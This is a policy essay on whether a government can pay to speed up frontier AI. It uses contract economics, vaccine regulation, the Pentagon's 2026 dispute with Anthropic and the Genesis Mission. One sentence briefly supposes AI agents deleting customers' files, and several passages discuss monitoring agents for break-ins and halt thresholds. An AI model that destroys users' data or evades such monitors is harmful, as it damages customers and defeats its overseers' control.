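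Krishnan's objection about delay also has some merit. The same abilities that make a model dangerous can help companies find and repair flaws in their own software, so holding back a good model leaves those flaws unrepaired for longer. This supports quick tests and early access for defenders, which the June order provides for. It's a weaker argument against publishing a limit, since a company that knows the limit can test its model before submitting it.

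Drug standards also took decades to develop. The first federal drug law, in 1906, was mainly about honest labels. In 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had not tested whether the solvent was poisonous, and the law did not require it to. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it began requiring evidence that they worked.

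That second change followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies worldwide. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better safety data. She had no numerical limit to apply, but the 1938 law gave the FDA the power to keep the drug off the market while it asked for more evidence. The June 2026 order gives no official that power over an AI model.

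## Does fast private progress show that no agreed target is needed?

Frontier AI has advanced very fast without an agreed target, capability ceiling or safety standard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. The companies' progress challenges the view that speed depends on a clear goal.

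### How much money, and how fast?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes xAI, expect to invest up to $828 billion in data centers, chips and other infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The seven innovation missions that D'Souza and colleagues list, from the Manhattan Project to Operation Warp Speed, cost about $581 billion in total, in 2023 dollars. At $828 billion a year, the five companies would spend $18 billion, the usual figure for Operation Warp Speed's budget, every eight days.

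AI has also become much cheaper for the same performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites other research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another.

AI now does some AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined the company from inside and found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026).

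### What do the companies steer by?

One guide is pretraining loss, the measure of prediction error that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed as a basis for shared limits. A language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right one a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

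Researchers can calculate pretraining loss before anybody has decided what the model is for, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI has published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right fragment rose about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

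Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 could have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, because loss does not account for later training. Companies therefore also track benchmarks, and find new ones when the old ones become too easy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single index that stays useful after models master any one of them.

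Revenue also guides companies. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July. As the headline suggests, customers don't always want the most capable model, so demand can push a company toward cheaper products while benchmarks favor stronger ones.

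The companies also watch each other. According to the website Globaia, the record on Epoch AI's index has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023, or about once every four months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the leaders are very close, using ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time. According to the report, competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

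### Are these success criteria under another name?

Success criteria are often clear for individual tasks. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a piece of training code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic says Claude is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

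In a larger experiment, AI agents worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The Office of Scientific Research and Development likewise gave its projects definite aims in the Second World War, though its own aim was very broad. So the success of frontier AI is poor evidence that researchers don't need goals in their daily work.

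For the technology as a whole, the companies have a looser standard than a fixed target. To keep improving, a company only needs to know whether its new model is better than its last one or a rival's, not what score would count as finished. The FDA needed a threshold because it had to give a yes or no answer about each vaccine.

| Guide | Public? | Does it give a pass or fail? | Who can change it? |
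|---|---|---|---|
| FDA vaccine criteria | Yes | Yes | FDA |
| Pretraining loss | Rarely | No | Each company |
| Benchmarks | Mostly | No | Test designers; companies choose which to use |
| Revenue | Partly | No | Customers, through what they buy |
| Position against rivals | Mostly | No | Rivals, by improving |

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best measures private. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "took some consideration" because they would show competitors where the company stood. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them.

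A government could not simply adopt these private measures as targets. A company that uses loss to guide its own research has no reason to cheat, but it would have one if a contract or a legal limit depended on the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within a limit on loss while being as dangerous as a model that broke it. If the government instead paid for low loss, companies would have a reason to neglect later training. Similarly, Anthropic treats the number of lines of code as a rough sign of acceleration but does not reward its staff for producing them.

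### Progress and accountable spending

The speed of frontier AI refutes the claim that technology can advance quickly only if people agree on a target. But the argument from clear goals depends only on a narrower claim, that a government can't pay for a result and leave the design to others unless somebody can check that the result has been achieved. Private progress doesn't contradict this, because investors aren't buying a specified result.

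Investors can also hold companies to account by selling their shares, which does not require a definition of AGI. Four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses generated. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. Investors can keep their shares if a company abandons its plans and finds something more profitable to do.

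Taxpayers can't sell their share of a government program, and they may care a great deal if it changes direction. DARPA may have made a sensible technical choice when it shifted Strategic Computing from machine intelligence to fast scientific computers, but Congress had paid for something else. A target agreed in advance gives legislators and auditors something to compare with what the program delivers.

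Models can also improve in general without meeting a particular buyer's needs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two highest on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. If a government had agreed to pay for the top score on that index in the hope of replacing some of its analysts, it would have had to pay even though the models could not replace them.

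Public spending does not always need such criteria. Governments give research grants without specifying the discovery, and rely on expert reviewers and expense audits. Operation Warp Speed itself paid five of its six companies mostly for work as they did it, under close supervision. This approach is harder to justify when a government spends hundreds of billions of dollars in a hurry, because reviewers have little time to notice that the work has gone wrong.

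### Is there a gap for public money to fill?

D'Souza and colleagues set five conditions for a crash program, one of which is an inadequate commercial market. They argue that if an innovation has a ready market, a crash program has no problem to solve. By this standard, general AI capability is a very poor candidate, since another $18 billion would add about 2% to what the five companies already spend.

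They do make an exception for speed. A company may get the same price for a product now or in five years, so it has too little reason to hurry, even if it will develop the product eventually. That was a problem with vaccines, but it hardly describes AI companies that overtake each other every few months.

The market is probably less adequate for security. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion and the rest of the country $50 billion, and the developer could spend $2 billion to cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The investment would save the country as a whole $11 billion on average, but only $1 billion of that would go to the developer, which would therefore lose money. Companies guard their secrets, as Anthropic's redactions show, but they have more reason to hide them from competitors than from a foreign army that wouldn't compete for their customers.

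Defending other people's software has a similar problem. Anthropic reports that a project using Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems in its first weeks, and that the hard part now is repairing them fast enough. AI companies can sell the tools that find flaws, but much of the benefit of a repair goes to strangers, who may never know about it. D'Souza and colleagues make much the same point about vaccines, that people are often unwilling to pay extra to protect others from infection.

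Commercial incentives support some kinds of safety research more than others. A company has good commercial reasons to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, and OpenAI already uses a lot of computing power for monitoring. A company has less reason to prevent harm to people who will never be its customers, or to pay for research that would help its competitors equally. Independent testing is also hard to fund commercially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Congress set a $10 million limit for expanding the federal testing center, an amount the five companies spend in about six minutes.

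For public-interest uses, the answer depends largely on who would pay. D'Souza and colleagues suggest that a cure for cancer may need less public money than people assume, because whoever finds one will earn a fortune. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that designs cancer drugs, but not to one that seeks treatments for diseases of the very poor.

These gaps are hard to measure. Economists could estimate what an early course of COVID-19 vaccine was worth and compare that with its price, but the value of better AI security depends on thefts and disasters that may never happen.

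### The national security argument

Advocates of a state program can reply that a government can learn very little from a commercial market about whether the country is moving fast enough. D'Souza and colleagues believe that the United States would not have built an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany if it had relied on the market and on normal government practice. If advanced AI could decide a war, an extra year's lead might be worth far more to the country than any company could earn from it. On this view, a company that doubles its speed may still be too slow, and may lose all its gains to a foreign spy.

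The case for more speed is currently fairly weak. Epoch AI estimates that a major Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it is no sign that private American companies are investing too cautiously. Anthropic, which is setting much of the pace, thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

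The argument about theft is stronger. A rival that copies a finished model avoids the cost of training it and needs chips only to run it. But this doesn't support a program to speed up AI development, because faster progress by American companies gives rivals more to steal. Strict security also takes time, as when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. A government that took the risk of theft seriously might have to accept slower progress.

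### Would a common target have made AI faster?

Nobody can know how fast the field would have moved with a common target, because there is no second AI industry to compare with this one. A target might have helped by getting companies to share ideas they now hide from each other and by reducing duplicated work.

An agreed target might also have slowed companies down. Suppose that in 2022 the government had offered to pay them for reducing pretraining loss, which would have been a reasonable choice then. Loss fell slowly over the next three years, while models improved a great deal through reinforcement learning. The contract would have paid almost nothing for the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, so companies might have put less effort into reinforcement learning. DARPA made a similar mistake in the 1980s when it built its targets around expert systems and discounted neural networks.

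Even a second industry would not settle the question, because there is no agreed way to measure speed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, so a rise from 120 to 130 on an index may be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 160 to 170. Different measures also give different results within a single company. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey that March, the median researcher reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and METR later put the company's overall pace at about twice that of a year before.

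## Can a government pay for faster AI without deciding what to build?

To pay for better AI security, or for research that companies neglect, a government would have to write down what it was buying. It can make some decisions about the product and leave the rest to companies, although critics of a state program fear that officials would then be deciding what the industry builds. There are at least four separate decisions: what kind of product to make, how good it has to be, how to make it, and who may use it for what.

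| Decision | COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 | A general AI model today |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of product | Government | Company |
| How good it must be | FDA | Company |
| How to make it | Mostly companies, on platforms that officials chose | Company |
| Who may use it, for what | FDA, federal advisers and the states | Company, within the law |

Under Operation Warp Speed, the government made the first two decisions for vaccines and left much of the third to companies. The program is therefore not an example of a government paying for speed without deciding what to build.

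A target for AI could still interfere with companies more than the vaccine criteria did. Companies train general models for thousands of tasks, and if a government pays for performance on one task, a model may get worse at the others.

### What can a contract pay for?

A court can enforce a contract term only if it can tell whether the company has met it. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out something that matters, either because nobody foresaw it or because no outsider could verify it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses this idea to work out when a government should hire a company and when to do the work itself.

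In their model, a company provides a service, such as running a prison, for a fixed price. It can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality:

benefit to society = B₀ − b(*e*) + β(*i*)

cost to the company = C₀ − c(*e*)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service described in the contract. Cutting costs saves the company c(*e*) but reduces quality by b(*e*), and β(*i*) is the value of any improvements minus the cost of providing them. The company's effort is an extra cost. Both sides can see these changes, but neither could prove them in court, so the price can't depend on them.

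The company keeps all of the savings and ignores the lost quality. Suppose a cut saves it $10 million, takes $5 million of effort and does $8 million of damage to quality. The company gains $5 million, but society loses $3 million. The company also makes too few improvements, because it has to bargain with the government for extra payment and, in the model, they split the gain equally. An improvement worth $10 million that takes $6 million of effort would be worthwhile, but the company would get only $5 million for it.

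Government employees have less reason than private contractors to innovate or cut costs, since they need approval for any change and their employer can replace them. Hart and colleagues therefore favor private companies where innovation matters and a contract can prevent harmful cost-cutting, as with weapons, whose performance the buyer can specify. They favor government employees for foreign policy, because nobody can list in advance everything that diplomats will have to do. If a private company ran foreign policy, the government would have to pay the company more whenever the government wanted to change policy.

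Their evidence on quality is thin. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries over 15 months, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

Frontier AI does not fit neatly into either group. Innovation matters a great deal, which favors private companies. But a company could also save money by doing less safety work, and a court might be unable to tell. Hart and colleagues see a similar conflict in schools and think competition can resolve it, because parents can move their children. They are less confident about hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital skimps on their care. AI customers can switch suppliers easily, but like patients, they may not notice poor safety work, and the people harmed may not be customers.

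### Paying for a benchmark

A second problem arises when a buyer can measure only part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate it with proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in South Carolina was caught in 1989 giving students the answers.

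The same thing could happen at an AI lab. Suppose a lab has 50 engineer-weeks to divide between a benchmark and safety work that nobody outside the lab can measure. Progress on each task equals the square root of the weeks spent on it, so 25 weeks produce 5 units, and each further week adds less than the one before. A unit of either kind is worth $10 million to the public and $1 million to the lab, which wants to sell its model and avoid accidents.

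Without a contract, the lab splits its time evenly and produces 5 units of each, worth $100 million to the public. Now the government offers $6 million for each unit of benchmark progress. A benchmark unit is then worth $7 million to the lab and a safety unit is still worth $1 million. The lab does best when another week on either task would bring it the same gain:

7 ÷ √(benchmark weeks) = 1 ÷ √(safety weeks)

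It therefore spends 49 weeks on the benchmark and 1 on safety. Benchmark progress rises from 5 units to 7, but safety progress falls from 5 units to 1. The government has paid $42 million, and the public is $20 million worse off even before counting that payment.

| Contract | Weeks on benchmark | Weeks on safety | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a flat fee | 25 | 25 | $100 million |
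| $6 million per benchmark unit | 49 | 1 | $80 million |
| The same, if the lab doubles its staff | 98 | 2 | $113 million |
| A flat fee that pays for double the staff | 50 | 50 | $141 million |

The third row shows the best case for paying by results, which is that the money may attract more people to the work. Even if it does, the government would pay about $59 million for a gain of $13 million. A flat fee for a larger team does better in this example, provided the government can check that the lab hired the extra engineers.

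The result depends on how much the work that the benchmark doesn't measure matters. If a unit of safety progress were worth only $1 million to the public, the benchmark payment would raise the total value from $55 million to $71 million. So it makes sense to pay for benchmark results when the test covers nearly everything the buyer cares about.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version. If a contractor must divide time between a measurable task and an important one that can't be measured, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed amount, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would be easy to write into a contract, but the builder might take less care in order to finish sooner. Their proof assumes that people will do some useful work without being paid for results.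 A flat fee would not get a lab to start safety work if it would otherwise do none.

The government could also pay for safety results. In the example, paying $6 million for each unit of either kind of progress would restore the even split, but only if a test could measure safety well. Or the government could give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A government could offer developers a prize for a benchmark and give independent safety researchers fixed grants. This would work for general research, but outsiders can do little to repair a developer's model.

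Vaccine makers had less room to neglect safety because the trial that measured efficacy also recorded side effects, and the FDA could reject the vaccine for poor results on either.

### Six ways to pay

The form of the contract determines how many of the four decisions the government has to make.

| What the government pays for | What it must specify | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as power and computing | Amount, place and date | Companies would have bought them anyway |
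| Effort | Research area and allowed costs | Companies exaggerate costs or assign weak staff |
| Staged milestones | A series of intermediate results | Companies build for the demonstration |
| A benchmark score | Test, setup and pass mark | Companies neglect whatever the test leaves out |
| Access to existing models | Price, security and permitted uses | Development does not speed up |
| A narrow product | Its function and an acceptance test | Officials choose the wrong product |

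Paying for inputs such as electricity and computing is the closest a government can come to buying speed without choosing a product. It can easily verify that a power station delivers a gigawatt, and companies can use the electricity for whatever they like. But companies already spend heavily on these inputs, and subsidies can replace some of that spending. If the government gives a company $10 billion for computing, and the company would have spent $8 billion anyway, the country gets only $2 billion of extra computing. Subsidized computing also favors methods that need a lot of it, so it affects how companies build AI.

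A government can pay for effort without specifying the results, but someone has to supervise the work. Good supervision requires people who understand frontier AI, and AI companies are competing to hire them.

The government paid most of the vaccine makers by milestones, which was reasonable because everyone knew the main steps in making a vaccine. DARPA's planners knew much less about the steps toward a self-driving vehicle, and their contractor ended up preparing for demonstrations.

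A government that buys access to existing models makes few technical decisions. *A marketplace for mission-ready AI* (Long, Patel and Kandasamy, 2025) proposes that the Pentagon pay companies only when military units use their models. Companies could train models on government data and submit them for any use they thought relevant. Units would choose from a catalog and could stop using a model at the end of any month.

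This would let users decide which products were worth having, but officials would still choose the data, the common performance measures and the vetting rules for the catalog. The plan suits small models that companies can adapt cheaply. No company would train a frontier model for the Pentagon alone if the Pentagon paid nothing up front and could leave after a month. Kandasamy runs a company that sells battlefield AI, and such companies would benefit from easier access to military data and buyers.

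A narrow product is the closest match to a vaccine. For example, a government could buy a tool that monitors AI agents for break-ins. The contract might require the tool to catch at least 95% of the break-ins in a secret set of 10,000 agent records and to raise false alarms on no more than 1% of the harmless records. If 100 of the records contained a break-in, a tool that just passed would catch 95 and raise 99 false alarms, so about half of its warnings would be correct. The buyer could decide beforehand whether that was good enough. A secured data center could have a similar test, in which hired experts try to steal a model.

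Officials would choose the product and the standard it must meet, as they did for vaccines, and companies would choose the method. AIR-10, a proposed AI system that would speed up research tenfold, would be a much larger purchase of the same type. A narrower product is easier to test but does less to speed up AI as a whole.

### The Pentagon's awards

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". In these workflows, AI uses tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. The announcement included no performance target.

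The lack of a target makes sense because the office wanted to speed up the military's use of AI, not the development of new models. It called its approach "commercial-first". The four companies had already built their models for other customers, and $800 million split among them would have done little to speed up the next ones.

The awards also show one way to avoid choosing between technical approaches. The Pentagon hired four competing companies and could shift spending toward whichever proved most useful. This resembles Operation Warp Speed's six vaccine contracts, except that the Pentagon had no common trial to show which company had succeeded.

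### Who decides what the military may do with a model?

The contracts settled the fourth decision only briefly. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI operates weapons without a person directing them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used its model.

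In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its model without the restrictions.

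About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also banned defense contractors from doing business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

This resembles the problem that Hart and colleagues describe for foreign policy. The Pentagon's requirements changed after it had signed, and it had to bargain with a company over something it wanted. Hart and colleagues also argue that no government should privatize its armed forces, since a private owner could withhold weapons in an emergency. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, saying that the military faces uncertainty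 in its operations if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

But Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon than the model assumes. In the model, the government has only one possible supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. A buyer with other suppliers can stop buying from one it dislikes. The government's penalties went much further than that, and the courts had to judge those penalties.

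Part of the disagreement was about the second decision, how good the product has to be. Anthropic thought its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If both sides had accepted a test of reliability, they could have agreed to permit this use once a model passed. No test could have settled the argument about surveillance, because Anthropic also believed that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

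Two laws let the government label a supplier a risk. Anthropic challenged its designations under them in separate courts, and the courts have split. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while it considered the case. According to the court's order, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Anthropic's refusal to permit the two uses prompted the designation.

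On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims about the other designation and the wider ban. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

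The appeals court ruled two to one for the government on September 25. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic signed the White House Accord four days later, but in October it still asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

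The dispute could make future programs more expensive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Suppose a company expects $40 million in profit from a $200 million contract, but sees a 5% chance that a later disagreement will cost it $1 billion in other business. The expected loss from a disagreement is $50 million, which exceeds the profit, so the company should turn the contract down or ask for more money.

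It also shows a limit to the government's neutrality. Operation Warp Speed could be indifferent to which vaccine succeeded because all of them had the same use. According to the undisputed record in California, Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on the model's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions. The Pentagon still dropped the company, which a program that judged AI only by its performance would not have done.

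### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the federal government's main attempt at a national AI program. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs it, mainly to speed up science with AI rather than to speed up AI itself.

The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges of national importance. In February 2026 the department published a list of 26, in areas such as nuclear power, critical minerals and the electricity grid. The government therefore chose which problems AI should help to solve and left much of the method to researchers.

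Some of these challenges could have good acceptance tests, because an engineer can measure how much electricity a reactor produces or how pure a mineral is. The program's overall aims are much harder to test. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the program as an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", a goal defined by comparison with rivals. Officials have also said they want to double the productivity of American research within a decade, but there is no agreed measure of research productivity. If they counted papers, for example, researchers could raise the count by using AI to write more of them.

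The order's main technical deadline was also easy to meet. By August 21, 2026, the department had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial version of the platform for at least one challenge. It could do that without solving any of them.

The Department of Energy announced its first research projects a month before that deadline, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). It selected 18 more in October, bringing the first year's total to 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the October projects were in the larger, second phase of funding. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the new second-phase awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each.

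The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) says that over the year the mission mobilized scientists, secured billions of dollars in partnerships and laid the foundation for discoveries. These are mostly inputs. The projects had been running for only a few months, so it would be unfair to expect many discoveries yet, but the government will eventually need to compare results with the challenges it chose.

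Money is another difference from Operation Warp Speed. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, the commentator Zhang Zhipeng counts six places where the executive order makes the work "subject to available appropriations". A year later, the program's director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Gil also denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Clare Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

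Zhang Zhipeng's larger complaint is that the state has become a customer. In the Manhattan Project, it hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, while Genesis depends on technology and data that companies own. But the government was mostly a customer for COVID-19 vaccines too, and it got them quickly. It had a single result to ask for then, which it lacks for Genesis as a whole.

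### An Apollo program for AI

Matt Chessen and Craig Martell propose a still broader program. Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and Martell was the first head of the Pentagon office that later made the 2025 awards. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that the country should copy Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project. Each of those programs cost about 0.4% of the country's economic output a year, a share that Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today.

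Like Dean Ball, they think AGI will be more like a technology with countless uses than like a bomb. If so, the country that benefits most will be the one that puts AI to the best use, which may not be the one that builds it first. A secret military project would do little to spread the technology. It might also make people distrust AI, as they came to distrust nuclear power partly because of its association with weapons.

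They propose seven lines of work:

1. Spread AI through the economy, with education and local advice for small businesses.
2. Build useful applications in education, health care, government services and cyber defense.
3. Fund technical approaches that companies neglect.
4. Research safety and security.
5. Build a national collection of data, including records of how experts solve problems.
6. Expand energy production, especially nuclear power.
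7. Use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race with China.

Much of this would fill gaps left by the market. A company has little reason to teach small businesses to use a rival's model, or to fund a technical approach that may take 20 years to work. A broad program is also less exposed to one bad choice. If officials pick seven goals and two turn out to be mistakes, the other five can continue. The Office of Scientific Research and Development worked somewhat like this in the Second World War.

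However, the program would have to choose more targets than a single project would. Chessen and Martell want applications that are "measurably effective", so somebody would have to choose the measures. Test scores are the obvious measure for personalized education, but judging AI tutors by them would reward the same narrow teaching that critics feared from teachers. Cyber defense is easier to measure, because officials could plant flaws in test software and time how quickly an AI system finds and repairs them.

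The third line of work would require the government to make more technical choices than vaccine officials usually did. To fund neglected approaches, officials or their advisers would have to decide which ones deserved money. Government research agencies do this all the time, and it may be worth doing here, but it would give the state more influence over the third decision.

Chessen and Martell also want AGI to be trustworthy and to "reflect American values". Americans disagree about their values, so a contract that required this would let officials decide which values counted.

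Apollo had one clear test of success, which was landing people on the Moon. Its educational programs and new technologies were side benefits. This proposal makes such benefits the goal, and no single event would show Congress that the program had succeeded. Congress could judge the parts separately, but only if each had its own criteria.

### The case against state direction

*The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that a government-built AI would be obsolete before it was finished. Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote it in response to a proposal for a public AI model that would compete with private ones. He points to the failed launch of Healthcare.gov and to tax officials who recently needed billions of dollars to update their computer systems.

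Nighohossian also expects politics to distort the work. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centers. Future administrations might require union labor or American equipment, which could raise costs and cause delays. Officials would have to decide which sources the model should trust, and the answer might change with the president.

These are good reasons not to have civil servants build a frontier model. They are weaker reasons not to hire companies to build one, since the companies would keep their engineers and data centers. But contracts can include political conditions too. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A company that wants federal customers may change its model to comply, even if the government paid nothing toward developing it.

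Nighohossian accepts that the government should use AI, so officials still have to decide which models are good enough for their own work and what they may do with them, as the Pentagon did. They can avoid setting a national target by leaving the direction of the whole industry to investors and customers, but then the government is buying what companies have already made rather than paying to speed up development.

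Nighohossian writes that governments are fairly good at running programs "under well-defined rules", such as sending out Social Security checks. That is an argument against a vague national AI program, but not against a narrow purchase with a clear test of success.

### Would ownership remove the problem?

The government could instead take over frontier development. Officials could then redirect the researchers without renegotiating a contract, and no company could limit how the military used the result. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without recommending one. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might be able to create one under the Defense Production Act by controlling the supply of chips, though legal experts dispute this.

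The project would still need success criteria. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends clear levels of risk at which work must stop, and checkpoints at which researchers must show that it is safe to continue. A board with legal authority from Congress would approve the training of new models. She finds that company safety frameworks do not yet provide good enough thresholds. When she wrote, only xAI had specified the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous abilities, and it had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

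The plan would also require researchers to report dangerous abilities well before those abilities reached the level that would trigger a halt, so that leaders had time to act. Government employees would have to set both the reporting level and the halt level. They would face the same gaps in the science of testing as a buyer writing a contract, and they would be judging their own project.
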